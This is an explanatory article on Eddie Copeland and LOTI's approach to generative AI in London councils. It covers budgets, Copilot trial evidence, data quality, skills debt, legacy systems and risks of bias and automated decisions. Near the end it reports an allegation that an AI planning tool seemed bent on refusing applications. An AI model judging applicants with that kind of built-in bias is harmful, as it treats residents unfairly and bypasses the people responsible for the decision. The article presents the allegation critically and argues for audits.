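# Eddie Copeland on generative AI in public services: opportunities, risks and what councils need

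## Eddie Copeland's role and his record on AI

Eddie Copeland has led the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), the shared innovation team of London's councils, since it started in 2019. He advises the people who run those councils on technology, data and new ways of working, and by 2026 many of them were asking him about generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. AI appears fairly late in his published work, most of which is about public services in general.

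Before LOTI, Copeland was director of government innovation at Nesta, a British think tank, where his work strengthened his belief that cities should collaborate more on digital services and data. In *Eddie Copeland, director, London Office of Technology and Innovation*, a Computer Weekly interview about LOTI's plans for 2022, he accepted that some of his old policy recommendations were naive and said the reality was "way harder than any of my reports".

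### LOTI and its members

London has 33 local authorities: 32 boroughs and the City of London. Rob Miller lists their responsibilities in *Finding the opportunities for radical transformation in local public services*, a write-up of a panel discussion for the consultancy Public Digital: streets, libraries, parks, social housing, planning, and services people depend on when things go wrong, such as social care, safeguarding and help with homelessness. The boroughs do much the same work, but often separately. Copeland complains in *Reaping the benefits of collaboration on technology and innovation piece by piece*, an article for the local government magazine The MJ, that neighbouring authorities too often pay the same consultants to solve the same problems differently.

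LOTI is an attempt to fix that. It began in July 2019 with 15 boroughs and now has 27, together with the Greater London Authority (GLA), the capital's city-wide government, and London Councils, the boroughs' joint body, which hosts the team. The number of boroughs varies slightly, and Copeland put it at 28 in LOTI's *What's the LOTI Model?* in March 2024. LOTI has ten staff. According to the GLA's *Evaluation of the London Office of Technology and Innovation*, which Copeland presented to LOTI's readers in January 2024, each member borough paid £30,000 a year, and the GLA and London Councils paid £100,000 each. With 27 boroughs, the contributions total about £1m a year, far less than the cost of running one council's services.

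LOTI mostly works by getting councils to do things together. The examples below do not depend on generative AI. Copeland described its first year to Computer Weekly as "fixing the plumbing", meaning basics such as how boroughs share data. LOTI's second year was largely spent on Covid-19, when boroughs shared ways to find vulnerable households in their records. In an article for The MJ, he gives more recent examples. One is combining data from every borough and eight homelessness charities so that housing teams can see patterns of rough sleeping across the city. Another is putting the same temperature and humidity sensors into social housing in 20 boroughs to catch damp and mould early.

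### The shortage of money

Copeland's thinking about AI starts from council finances. In LOTI's *Public Service Reform*, a post of 17 March 2026, he says the British public sector has "more demand than we can ever meet" with its current budget and its current kind of service. The kind of service matters more to him. More money or cheaper administration would solve a problem that was only about the budget, but he thinks that some services can't meet demand however much their present arrangements are improved. He therefore splits innovation into two "buckets", one for improving existing services and one for designing new kinds.

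The clearest case is social care, which Copeland told Computer Weekly was the largest single item of spending for local authorities across the UK and the one that would put London's boroughs under most financial stress without reform. Miller recalls a forecast by Barnet Council in north London, made more than 14 years ago, that adults' and children's social care would use up all the funding for local services within 20 years. He thinks the forecast is well on its way to coming true, with special educational needs and homelessness adding to the cost. He writes that many councils are close to issuing a Section 114 notice, which is roughly equivalent to declaring bankruptcy.

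In the March 2026 post Copeland also says that London's boroughs alone face a £4bn funding shortfall, but he doesn't say over what period. Emma Foy's *AI*, an article marking a year since the government's AI action plan, cites the Local Government Association (LGA), the councils' national body, for a gap of more than £4bn over two years across the whole of England. The two figures can hardly cover the same two years on the same measure, because that would leave almost no shortfall outside London. Copeland's figure probably covers a longer period or counts something different. It gives an idea of the scale of the problem, but readers can't safely treat it as an annual deficit or compare it with a claimed AI saving without knowing what it covers.

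### Generative AI and how it reaches a council

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request, usually in ordinary language. Developers train a model on huge amounts of mostly public material, and the model composes new output from patterns in that material. Because it composes answers instead of looking them up, it can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. It can also reproduce biases in its training material.

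Councils had used other kinds of AI for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. LOTI's *Generative AI Guidance for Local Authority Leaders* (2023) mentions predictive analytics, older chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps), all with narrow uses. LOTI expected generative AI to spread further through an organisation, partly because anyone who can type a question can use it and because it can process the disorganised mix of documents that councils hold.

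In 2023 Sam Nutt, LOTI's researcher and data ethicist, distinguished three routes by which generative AI reaches a council. One is individual members of staff using a chatbot. LOTI's *Generative AI Guidance for Council Officers* (2023) gives the example of a transport researcher who has to brief a director on a think tank's report. The researcher pastes in a four-page summary, asks for an explanation, notices that the answer has left out what is new about the proposal, and asks again. The researcher then has the text rewritten in the format of an earlier briefing that the director liked, and adds a footnote to say that ChatGPT helped. The main point of the example is that the researcher checks the answers between requests. LOTI thought that using ChatGPT this way might save an hour or two.

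Councils can also use AI within their own software. A supplier may add an assistant to a product the council already has, as Microsoft has done with Copilot, or the council may apply a model to its own records, for example to summarise case notes or draft low-risk letters. LOTI expected this to have more impact than a standalone chatbot but to cost more at the start.

Residents can also use generative AI to write to the council, which can't control this because its procurement rules and staff policies don't apply to them. In 2023 councils were seeing outside use of AI mainly in job applications, but they worried about large numbers of automated letters and about fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images). In Government Transformation's *LOTI publishes guidance for local councils on using GenAI*, one local government representative predicted that AI would create extra work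 that only AI could deal with.

### LOTI's AI work since 2023

Nutt did LOTI's first research on the subject. He opened a month-long survey on 26 April 2023 with LOTI's *Survey Launch* (2023), inviting answers from council staff, developers, academics and campaigners. LOTI added interviews, two roundtables and desk research. On 6 September it published the results as *Guidance on Generative AI* (2023), a set of four documents: a page for leaders, a guide for all staff, a longer guide for chief information officers (CIOs) that it wrote with the AI company Faculty, and a report on the state of play.

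Nutt summarised the findings in *The State of Play of AI in Local Government* (2023). In most councils the only real use was by individual officers, typically those whose jobs involved a lot of research and writing, and a few who wrote code. Some councils were experimenting with more. The most popular ideas were searching public documents, logging and analysing call centre conversations, and writing routine letters on non-sensitive matters. Officers were nervous about privacy, bias, hallucination and public trust. Many were also anxious about their jobs, although Nutt thought replacement looked likely only in call centres and found little sign that councils were planning for it elsewhere.

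Councils mostly wanted to start with low-risk, high-reward uses. But Nutt pointed out that councils differ in what they count as risky, and that the same council may change its mind. He suggested that councils might need a process for judging risk in their own circumstances more than a fixed scale.

LOTI's practical advice was cautious. It told officers to consider themselves accountable for everything the AI produced, follow existing data policies and never upload residents' private information. It also told them to check whether outputs suited their social and political setting, disclose any significant use of AI, and make decisions themselves. UKAuthority's *LOTI identifies how councils can use generative AI* reported that the guide for CIOs recommended safe testing environments and synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) for high-risk uses.

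This material is now dated, and the evidence is limited. The survey had 37 respondents, more than a third of whom knew of no use of generative AI in their organisations. An open call that draws 37 people can identify ideas and concerns, but it can't measure how common anything is. The tools have also changed since the guidance, which treats Microsoft's Copilot as a future product.

Later surveys suggest a big change. In the LGA's *State of the sector* (2025), 95% of responding councils were using or exploring AI of some kind. But only a third of councils replied, and the LGA warned against treating them as representative; councils with nothing to report may well have ignored the questionnaire. The 95% also includes councils that were only exploring AI. A University of Birmingham review, LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, found that AI use was increasing but many councils still considered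 themselves at a fairly early stage, which seems the safer description.

LOTI's work moved from guidance to keeping councils in touch with each other. It launched an AI Network in 2024, which had more than 200 officers as members as of 2025, according to LOTI's *Responsible AI*. That is roughly seven or eight per member borough, enough for a council to hear what its neighbours are trying, though the figure doesn't measure how much any of them uses AI. A smaller working group within the network, originally for users of Copilot and Google's equivalent, Gemini, meets every month to compare notes on adopting generative AI. LOTI also worked with Faculty on possible uses in adult social care and housing, and gave Ealing Council a place to report on its Copilot trial. It has since added a template for designing AI uses, a guide to the law on automated decisions and a shared library of prompts that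 grew out of one in Croydon.

### Copeland's own statements

Very little of that output is credited to Copeland. LOTI's *Blog Archives* contain six posts on AI from April 2023 to January 2024, none of them by him, and twelve from September 2025 to October 2026, one of which he wrote.

His own posts from the same years are mostly about other subjects. *Latest insights from LOTI*, the site's index, lists twelve under his name between February 2023 and March 2024, on subjects such as continuous improvement, smart cities and why boroughs find it hard to agree on common technology. None of their summaries mentions AI. Talks, podcasts or interviews from 2023 and 2024 in which he discusses generative AI are hard to find, if they exist. This may be because Nutt was covering the subject. As a result, nobody can say with any confidence what Copeland thought of ChatGPT when it was new, or whether he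 has changed his mind.

In a July 2023 post explaining why LOTI was broadening its methods, Copeland ranked the kinds of change a council can make and called a change to technology and data alone the most superficial. He placed relationships, skills, ways of working and policies beneath that, and doubted that technology would make much difference without them. He didn't mention AI, but much of what he said about it three years later could have been predicted from the post.

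The index lists another twelve posts from May 2024 to July 2026. They include one on escaping old IT systems (September 2024) and one on what the national government's digital blueprint might mean for councils (May 2025). His earliest clear remark on AI in these years came on 27 November 2025, when he spoke on the panel that Miller wrote up, to 40 people in the room and more than 90 online. He said that AI was very useful and that LOTI's members had "incredible examples", but that "nearly all of it is about optimising what we've got".

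The article in The MJ is undated, but the magazine showed it beside items from March 2026. In its one paragraph on AI, Copeland says that the most valuable uses aren't yet clear and that councils in a region should divide the experiments among themselves. The post of 17 March 2026 uses AI as an example of a worthwhile but limited improvement. *Making the shift to a digital mindset in local government*, an Inside Local Government interview of uncertain date, is sponsored content for a course he was teaching in Australia and New Zealand. It opens with AI, but his quoted remarks are about data, technology in general and the need to begin with the people a council wants to help.

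His fullest statement by far is *Putting in place the enabling conditions for AI*, a post of 5 May 2026. He wrote it after visiting the leadership teams of several boroughs, who all wanted to know how to get the most out of AI. He told them that buying tools would achieve little unless they also dealt with their data, staff, processes and old systems. He published a review of LOTI's year in July 2026, and LOTI lists a post of 18 September in which he proposes a Centre for New Public Services to help councils design more radical solutions to their biggest problems.

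## Choosing the problem before the tool

Copeland's method for choosing technology is older than his published advice on AI, and it was originally about data. The fullest version is in *Six steps to using data more effectively in the public sector*, which the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) published on 3 October 2024 to promote a masterclass he was giving that November. The sponsored Inside Local Government interview has the same quotations and advertises the same course, so it probably dates from the same autumn. The date at the top, 12 March 2026, looks like the current date displayed by the website. Nobody in either article challenges what he says.

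Copeland applied the approach to AI in May 2026. In his post for LOTI on enabling conditions, he wrote that a team should set a destination, or "preferred future", and then ask what it would take to get there.

### The outcome questions

Copeland starts by asking leaders which outcome they want, including the specific people who should be better off and the ways in which they should be better off. He then applies what he calls the litmus test, which asks who could do something differently to achieve that outcome if they had more or better information. He says every government he has spoken to wants to skip this question. If leaders can't name a member of staff or a resident who would act differently, he thinks data isn't the answer to their problem. Next he asks whether the use is legal and ethical, and finally what else has to change, such as the service itself or the way teams work together.

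In one of Copeland's examples, councils in London use data to find unlicensed shared houses where landlords cram tenants into unsafe rooms. The aim is to help the tenants, presumably by having housing inspectors visit the most likely addresses first. But if the inspectors are already fully occupied with complaints, a better list of addresses will change very little until the council finds more inspectors or reduces their other work.

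The litmus test needs some adjustment for generative AI, which can do tasks and also supply information. The equivalent question is who could do something differently if a task took less time. This question is harder to answer honestly, because almost anyone can think of a use for an extra half hour.

Copeland refuses to use "data-driven" and "technology-driven" because he thinks they encourage leaders to let the data or the technology determine what they do. He wants leaders to set the goal and choose from all the tools available. His objection is partly about wording, since many organisations that call themselves data-driven only mean that they check the evidence before deciding. Copeland wants that too, and he hoped people would leave his masterclass asking of every decision whether anyone had checked the data.

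A council also has to know what kind of problem it has. LOTI's one-page Service Demand Canvas (2025) sorts demand into four types for this purpose. Real demand is what the service exists to meet, and symptomatic demand has a cause further upstream. Optional demand is for help the council has no legal duty to give, and misdirected demand comes from people who should have gone elsewhere. Each type needs a different response. If a third of the emails in an inbox arrive because another organisation keeps giving out the wrong address, the council should talk to that organisation before it buys software to sort them.

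Like Copeland, Denis Newman-Griffis and two colleagues recommend starting with the problem. The University of Sheffield's *New Report Outlines How Councils Can Safely Navigate AI* summarises their advice, which they drew from a workshop with South Yorkshire councils. They found that councils sometimes rush to buy expensive AI software without really understanding how it works. They recommend identifying a specific challenge in a service, then judging whether AI is the right fix, and setting goals that show real benefits to residents instead of vague promises of efficiency. This is good evidence that people who work with councils recognise the problem, but it doesn't show that councils do better when they follow the advice. Showing that would require comparing councils that followed it with councils that didn't.

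### The river and the bridge

In the May 2026 post, Copeland draws the borough leaders' question as a river. Residents' unmet needs are on the left bank and impact at scale is on the right, and the leaders want to know how AI can get them across. The obvious picture has a bridge and nothing else, which makes the job look like choosing the right product. Copeland says that people in digital government have been trying to undo this mistake for 15 years. In his version, four pillars hold the bridge up:

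- **Technology:** most AI tools have to exchange information with the systems a council already has.
- **Data:** it has to be good enough, and residents have to accept how the council uses it.
- **People:** staff and residents help to design the new service, along with specialists from outside the IT department.
- **Process:** the work itself changes, because adding AI to an old process may only move the queue. If AI halves the time it takes to draft an assessment but one manager still approves them all, the assessments will pile up on the manager's desk.

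He sums this up as "you cannot procure your way out of hard organisational change". A project at Birmingham City Council supports his point, because a better product would have removed few of its delays. Digital Birmingham's *From Manual Mayhem to Intelligent Automation* (2025) describes how a team there used software from UiPath to sort emails about council tax, benefits and business rates. The project began in July 2024 and the first release went live that December. In between, the team had to set up a test environment it hadn't planned for, build a connection to the email system that nobody there had built before, get data protection and security approvals, and reassure nervous colleagues.

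But some gains need hardly any organisational change. The LPIP Hub review of 101 council case studies includes Swindon, which used to pay over £600 for an Easy Read (simplified, more accessible) version of a five-to-ten-page document and now pays 7 to 10 pence with automation. Copeland accepts that a few AI applications may stand alone like this. In the review, the applications that save money are often of this kind, because the council can stop paying an outside supplier.

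In his picture, AI is also the bridge from the start. Under his own method, a council would first ask whether AI was the best way across. He probably drew it this way because he was answering leaders who had begun with AI, but a council that used only the picture could miss that question.

Copeland is positive about AI within these limits. He mentions greater efficiency, lower costs, and faster and more personal services for large numbers of people, but as promises leaders have heard, not results he has seen. He accepts that AI notes and drafts may help experienced staff do some work faster. His organisation, LOTI, suggests in *Agentic AI in Council Services* that AI could clear backlogs of applications, but his own post doesn't mention this.

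### Bucket 1 and Bucket 2

Copeland uses two buckets to put AI's benefits in proportion. Bucket 1 covers improvements to current services and is largely about balancing this year's budget. Bucket 2 covers new services, which should be ones a council can still afford in future. In his March 2026 post for LOTI, he explains the difference with three examples from health and care.

Copeland's Bucket 1 example is an adult social care inbox that gets hundreds of emails a day, some of them routine notifications and others desperate calls for help. AI can pick out the most urgent ones. He says councils should do this, but that it does not reduce demand or add capacity to provide care.

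The other two examples are in Bucket 2. A Dutch nursing home gives university students free rent in return for 30 hours a month of acting as neighbours to the residents. Ambulance services use an app called GoodSam to alert qualified first aiders near someone in cardiac arrest and show them where the patient and the nearest defibrillator are. Copeland says this triples the chances of survival, but gives no source.

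Copeland uses LOTI's Service Innovation Cards to explain how the examples differ. The cards list 36 things a team can change about a service. LOTI (2023) made them for workshops because it thought councils tend to use only 18 of the 36. Those 18 are blue. The rest are pink, for less familiar changes, or yellow, for different roles the public sector could play. Using AI to sort the inbox changes one blue factor, technology. The nursing home example changes who can be involved (pink), and Copeland gives the public sector two yellow roles in it, "Matchmaker" and "Incentiviser". GoodSam also brings in new people, and matches them to patients by sharing data.

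The number of cards a project uses doesn't measure how much good it does. GoodSam also shows that a Bucket 2 service can depend completely on technology, because it couldn't find first aiders without phones and location data. It belongs in Bucket 2 because somebody new turns up to help. So the test for an AI project is whether it leads to more help for people.

### Whether sorting an inbox adds capacity

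Copeland's claim about the inbox depends on how many emails arrive and how much time AI saves on each. Suppose, using invented figures, that the inbox gets 300 emails a day and each takes 3 minutes to read and sort, which adds up to 15 hours of work. If AI cuts the time to 1 minute per email, the work takes 5 hours and the council saves 10 hours a day. Over 21 working days that comes to 210 hours a month, the same as seven of the Dutch students.

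The 10 hours add care capacity only if qualified staff can spend them on care. Social workers who had been sorting the emails could make more visits, but administrative staff can't carry out care assessments, so the council would have to find them other work or reduce its spending on staff. Some of the time saved may also go on doing the existing job properly, because people interviewed for the LPIP Hub review said that council staff often work unpaid overtime and can't always follow every procedure. Copeland is therefore right that sorting emails adds no capacity by itself, but he is too categorical about what it can lead to.

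Birmingham's figures give some idea of what happens in practice, although its inbox is for revenues and benefits, not social care. Before the project, more than ten staff sorted over 2,000 emails a day. The tool now files about half of them automatically. The backlog fell from 5,000 emails in December 2023 to 1,000 in December 2024, but the tool only went live that month, so it is very unlikely to account for the whole drop. The council says the work freed two full-time agency staff.

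The Local Government Association's *Birmingham City Council* puts the saving from the same tool at £100,000 and over 5,500 staff hours a year. Those hours work out at a little over a minute for each email the tool files, which is believable. At least part of the £100,000 is probably cashable, meaning it reduces a budget, because a council can stop hiring agency staff much more easily than it can cut permanent jobs.

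### Time saved in trials

Most of the evidence on generative AI concerns office assistants and relies on users' own reports of how they spend their time. One large trial, the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no formal comparison group.

DWP (2026), a study by the Department for Work and Pensions, used a stronger method. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar staff without it, and adjusted for factors such as job role and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, about 4% of a working day. But the figures were still self-reported, nobody had measured the staff before the trial, and the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by their colleagues. The trial also left out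 frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, whose work is the most like a council's.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is more useful because its evaluators also watched people work. They gave out 1,000 licences for three months in late 2024, and about a third of the users kept a diary of their tasks for a week. In the diaries, data analysis with Copilot saved an average of 2 hours per task before adjustments. The evaluators then set the same tasks to six staff with Copilot and five without:

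| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12m 37s | 41m 34s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7m 30s | 7m 43s | 4.3 | 4 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10m 47s | 18m 30s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25m 01s | 20m 33s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for precise estimates, and those with Copilot may already have been better or worse at some of the tasks. But the data analysis result is a reason to be cautious about diaries, because people reported one of their biggest time savings on a task where the observed users were slower and less accurate. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, although it hadn't collected much data on that.

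The evidence from councils is mostly weaker. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports a pilot in which 20 staff used Magic Notes, which turns recordings of meetings into case notes. Practitioners said they saved around 11 hours a week, which is a very large saving if the figure is right. Of the 101 case studies that the LPIP Hub review covered, 44 put a number on the benefits, only 14 put a monetary value on them, and 12 claimed or expected cash savings. The review also cites the LGA's 2025 survey, which covered Copeland's first question, whether AI had benefited the users of councils' services. In that survey, 18% of councils said it had and 57% weren't sure.

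A few councils do say how they use the time saved. According to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, Kingston used the savings from Magic Notes to improve its prevention services. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports research by the Ada Lovelace Institute with 39 social workers in 17 authorities, many of whom already saw benefits from the time saved. Parker (2026) writes in the institute's *Scribe and prejudice* that such tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. If they do, a note-taking tool would pass Copeland's capacity test even though, like the inbox tool, it changes only the technology.

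### More capable agents and unplanned uses

Copeland's inbox example also suits his argument, because sorting an email doesn't by itself help anyone in social care. Other council work consists mostly of reading, checking and replying. If AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, can handle an information request or a council tax query from start to finish, they add capacity directly. LPIP Hub cites Hillingdon, where an automated voice system handles over 40% of calls and freed capacity equal to 25 to 30 full-time staff within three months. The two better-designed Copilot trials ended by March 2025 and tested an office assistant, so they provide little evidence of what agents can do now.

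Social care has intermediate cases. UKAuthority's *Richmond and Wandsworth test new uses for generative AI* describes a pilot in which an AI voice assistant phoned people on the waiting list for occupational therapy, and 74% of the calls collected the information needed to decide who should be seen first. This adds no therapists, but it saves time spent chasing updates. The extra demand that councils feared in 2023 has also begun to arrive. LOTI says AI-written information requests and challenges to parking fines risk overwhelming boroughs. If demand doubled, a council that had automated half the work would still have as much left as before.

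Another objection is that people often can't name the problem until they have tried the tool. At a round table reported by The MJ, one participant wanted councils to make sure that AI was switched on, because the opportunities were huge. The Department for Business and Trade evaluation provides some support for this objection, because it describes two benefits of Copilot that a list of service problems would probably not have included. A member of staff with a hearing disability could relax in meetings, knowing that Copilot would catch anything they missed, and someone whose first language isn't English began to aim for a more senior career.

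The same evaluation also shows why discovery isn't enough. Its diaries included "novel" tasks, which people did only because they had Copilot, and the evaluators counted the time spent on them as extra work. This undervalues any new task that was worth doing. But for data analysis, removing novel tasks cut the average saving from 1.7 hours to 0.6, so people were evidently using Copilot for a lot of analysis they wouldn't otherwise have done, and the observed users did data analysis badly. A council can let staff find new uses, as LOTI's shared prompt library encourages, and ask Copeland's first question before paying to spread any of them.

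## Risks to residents, staff and council systems

Copeland mostly attributes AI's risks to poor preparation by councils. In his May 2026 post for LOTI, he worries about councils that use bad records, sign the wrong contracts or leave residents out of the design. He says much less about what happens when a council prepares well and the AI still gets something wrong.

### Poor data and alarmed residents

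Copeland writes that AI "will help us make faster bad decisions" if the data is poor. An officer who sees an odd address on a tenant's record may phone the tenant, but software processing the same records could send hundreds of letters to the wrong people before anyone notices.

Accurate data can mislead too. The Local Government Association gives the example of records from a scheme aimed at particular ethnic or socio-economic groups. A model trained on those records will find patterns that partly reflect whom the council chose to target. At a July 2025 webinar reported in Global Government Forum's *Slick cities* (2025), Copeland said the goal in social care was for AI to learn from old case notes and suggest actions that had worked in similar cases. Those notes have a similar limit, because they only cover the help that social workers offered. If social workers rarely offered respite care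 to some kinds of family, the notes can't show whether it would have worked for those families.

Copeland's main remedy is to involve information governance staff, who decide how a council may hold, use and share data. He told Inside Local Government that bringing them in at the design stage can turn them from a "perceived blocker" into people who make a project possible. In BABLE's podcast *LOTI* (2025), he said LOTI had hired London's first city-wide information governance lead about three years earlier. He says data-sharing agreements between boroughs now take weeks, whereas they used to take two years, or as many as ten in extreme cases. One result is that four boroughs have automatically enrolled 300 children for free school meals, which they had been missing because they went to school outside their home borough.

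Information governance staff can establish whether a council may use a record, and they can remind a service that the law requires accuracy, but they usually can't tell whether a tenant has moved. Somebody who knows the service has to check a sample of the records and correct them before the AI uses them.

Copeland's other worry about data is that a use of AI that "spooks" residents could set back the good uses by years. He wants councils to design services with residents, because people have often refused to use digital tools that officials designed without them. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' research for the UK government, found that people's trust in public sector algorithms depended more on the setting than on what they already knew or thought about technology. They considered how likely a bad outcome was and how serious it would be. This research is older,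 so it can't show how far residents trust councils with AI today. But it suggests that councils will build more trust by taking care over the uses that could hurt someone than by explaining AI in general.

The wide backlash Copeland fears has a precedent. The Dutch government fell in 2021 over what people saw as discriminatory use of automated systems to detect benefit fraud, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026). People were angry about how the state had treated them, and a better introduction to the software wouldn't have resolved that. Designing with residents protects them from such treatment only if they can persuade the council to drop an idea.

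Residents who dislike a chatbot can phone the council instead, but families on the housing list can't opt out of software that ranks their applications.

### Skills debt and human contact

An experienced social worker can correct an AI draft because they have written hundreds of reports themselves. Copeland uses the term "skills debt" for the risk that, after three years of AI writing most reports, experienced staff will lose the ability to assess and edit the drafts and new staff will never acquire it.

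Copeland asks whether AI could erode staff's skills, but gives no evidence that this is happening. In the podcast for BABLE he says councils should look in a year or two at what AI has done to social workers, and that a lot of this is unknowable at present. He suggests starting small and controlling the risk while finding out. That would work for a note-taking tool in one team, but it is less useful for an office assistant that all staff get at once, because there would be nobody without it to compare them with. A council would also need to know how skilled its staff were at the start. It could ask them to write up a meeting unaided and find deliberate mistakes in an AI draft, then repeat the exercise a year later.

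Staff may already be worse at checking AI output than they think. The Department for Business and Trade observed a few Copilot users, who missed the tool's mistakes and produced inaccurate slides and spreadsheets. This doesn't show that they had lost any skill.

Councils currently rely on officers' checks as their main protection against errors. The French data protection regulator, CNIL (2024), points out that combining human judgement with software only works if the person can fully assess what the software produces. Skills debt therefore weakens this protection, and councils may not notice because it happens slowly. Some lost skills may not matter. If AI notes became so reliable that nobody had to check them, a council could let note-taking go, as offices let shorthand go.

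Few councils seem to have help with this. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) describes sessions on AI ethics that a government team held with 60 councils in April 2026. The councils said they lacked guidance on how AI affects the workforce, and that people usually reduce ethics to data protection and legal duties.

Copeland also warns against the "false economy" of turning human contact into a transaction. A chatbot may handle a conversation cheaply when the resident needs "to be seen, heard and validated" by a person. He says councils should ask "Do we have humans in meaningful places?", a question he credits to his LOTI colleague Sarbjit Bakhshi.

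The post gives no rule for deciding which enquiries an AI agent should pass to a person, and the subject of the enquiry isn't a reliable guide. Copeland told the Global Government Forum webinar about an AI agent in Islington that lets council tenants report repairs on WhatsApp, works out what is wrong and books an appointment. It replies in 92% of the languages spoken in the area, so some tenants probably find it much easier to use than an English phone line. But a tenant reporting a broken boiler for the third time may also mention that they have a newborn baby and can't cope. The safest design would let any resident reach a person easily and have staff read a sample of conversations to find any the agent should have passed on, though both measures would reduce the saving.

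### Old systems and new suppliers

Copeland says councils will struggle to connect AI tools to legacy systems that don't have APIs, let alone support for the newer Model Context Protocol. APIs let one program request data from another, and the protocol is a standard for connecting AI tools to other software. Without access to the housing system, for example, an AI assistant could draft a reply to a tenant about a repair but couldn't include the time of the plumber's visit.

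In November 2023, he explained why councils keep such systems in LOTI's *Why's it so difficult for councils to adopt the same technologies?*. An average city authority delivers about 500 services, and their systems depend on each other's data. Replacing one system usually also means changing how staff work. Councils also tend to write tenders that describe the system they already have, so only the current supplier or a few dominant ones can respond. *Understanding technical architecture across local government* (2026), a post on a government technology blog, reports a further difficulty in that councils have gaps in their documentation of how their systems fit together.

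In September 2024 Copeland set out four options in LOTI's *How to escape your legacy system*. A council can manage its current supplier better, buy a better equivalent, replace the old system one function at a time, or redesign the service and then choose technology for it. He prefers the last. For ten years he has asked councils whether they would design their services the same way if they started today, and nobody has said yes.

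For AI, though, replacing one function at a time may be more practical, because a council can start before it has redesigned anything. This only works if other tools can access the old system's data. LOTI offers boroughs tender wording that requires suppliers to provide this access, and Copeland wants it to be free and unlimited. A council halfway through a contract without such a clause may have to pay for access or wait.

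Contracts for AI itself carry the opposite risk. Copeland says new products supersede AI tools every five months, so councils that sign multi-year contracts will quickly build up outdated technology. He gives no source for the figure. If it is right, a three-year contract would outlast seven generations of product. But the supplier may improve its own product during the contract, as Microsoft does with Copilot, so the length matters less than whether the council can leave early. Very short contracts also mean more procurement, and Copeland complains that councils' procurement is so geared to huge IT systems that they struggle to test a tool costing tens of pounds.

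He then asks, without answering, whether councils can judge which suppliers share their values and meet their needs for security and data protection, and what they would do if a major AI supplier collapsed tomorrow. On the first question, the councils that spoke to MHCLG Digital said they lacked the skills and training to buy, use and govern AI tools. Another guide probably won't fix that. In April 2025 LOTI announced that it had helped to write one on buying AI responsibly, and a year later councils were complaining that the large amount of guidance was fragmented and too general. Sharing the work looks more promising. A borough with the right expertise could examine a supplier's security and give the results to the others, and Copeland already encourages boroughs to raise their complaints with big suppliers together.

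The damage from a collapse would depend on what the council could no longer do without the tool. Losing the software would be expensive and annoying if staff could still write their own case notes, but much harder for a council that had built up a skills debt.

### Bias, fabricated answers and automated decisions

Copeland's post on AI doesn't discuss bias, automated decisions or fabricated answers. The word "hallucinate" appears once, about staff who have to invent the expected benefits of a trial. None of the summaries of his LOTI posts from February 2023 to July 2026 mentions these risks. In the podcast, it is his colleague Genta Hajri who warns that AI can misinterpret what people say in social care and argues that a person must make the final decision.

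In his example of the social care inbox, Copeland doesn't discuss the urgent emails that AI might miss. If 30 emails a day are urgent and the tool recognises 95% of them, it will miss seven or eight in a five-day week. Tired staff miss emails too, so the tool might be an improvement, but a council can't know that unless it measures how many urgent emails each of them misses.

He used to write about automated decisions in detail. In February 2018, when he worked at Nesta, he drafted ten principles for algorithms that make or assist decisions in public services. Trendall (2018), in *Nesta proposes public sector code of conduct for AI decision making*, reported them at the time. UKAuthority's *Director of government innovation calls for feedback on 10 principles* gives most of the contents. Public bodies would:

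- publish what each algorithm was for, the data and assumptions behind it, and their own evaluations of its effects;
- tell people when an algorithm had influenced how the authority treated them;
- give auditors an identical copy to test;
- name a senior member of staff as responsible for what followed from its decisions;
- insure high-risk uses, so that they could compensate people harmed by mistakes.

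Copeland's reason was that public authorities usually have a monopoly, so people can't go elsewhere. He later turned the principles into 20 questions and then, in Nesta's *10 questions to answer before using AI*, into a shorter list that he called the minimum an organisation should be able to answer. He thought answering them would take a few minutes for a simple, low-risk use and much longer for a consequential one. His 2026 advice doesn't mention his earlier proposals for audits and compensation, though he may well still believe in all the principles.

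A recent allegation about planning software shows why an audit would be useful. In October 2026, Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, told a London Assembly committee about a tool he had seen while advising a Californian company that was bidding for the government's AI planning contract. According to *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026), Kiely said the tool seemed intent on finding a problem so that it could refuse permission. When he raised this, the company told him, "Oh, it will learn."

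Kiely didn't name the company or suggest that its tool was PlanAssist, the system Google Cloud built after winning the contract. He said the tool had processed only three or four applications. That is too few to establish a bias, since the applications may have deserved refusal. An auditor could run the tool on a hundred applications that planners had already decided and see whether it refused many that they had approved. Suitable material exists, because Camden gave the PlanAssist team about 100 decided applications to help develop that system, although past decisions can also be biased. Camden says its officers haven't used PlanAssist on live applications.

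A council can't accept a supplier's assurance instead of testing a product for bias. Shoosmiths cites a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused to reveal the details needed to test its software for bias, on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The court held that the refusal might be understandable but left the police unable to meet their own legal duty on equality, which they couldn't delegate. Councils have the same duty, so they need the right to test a product before they agree to buy it.

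Councils also receive fabricated material from outside. At the same Assembly hearing, Nissa Shahid of the engineering firm Arup said that planning lawyers often describe submissions in which "half the stuff has been made up". If a council uses AI to summarise the objections, an invented precedent could appear as fact in the planning officer's report.

### LOTI's position in "Humans in the Lead"

LOTI has filled part of the gap. On 11 May 2026, six days after Copeland's post, it published the Shoosmiths report on the law of automated decisions. *Humans in the Lead*, LOTI's introduction to the report, goes further than the law, stating that there must always be a person who can control the process, explain why something happened and respond to the resident.

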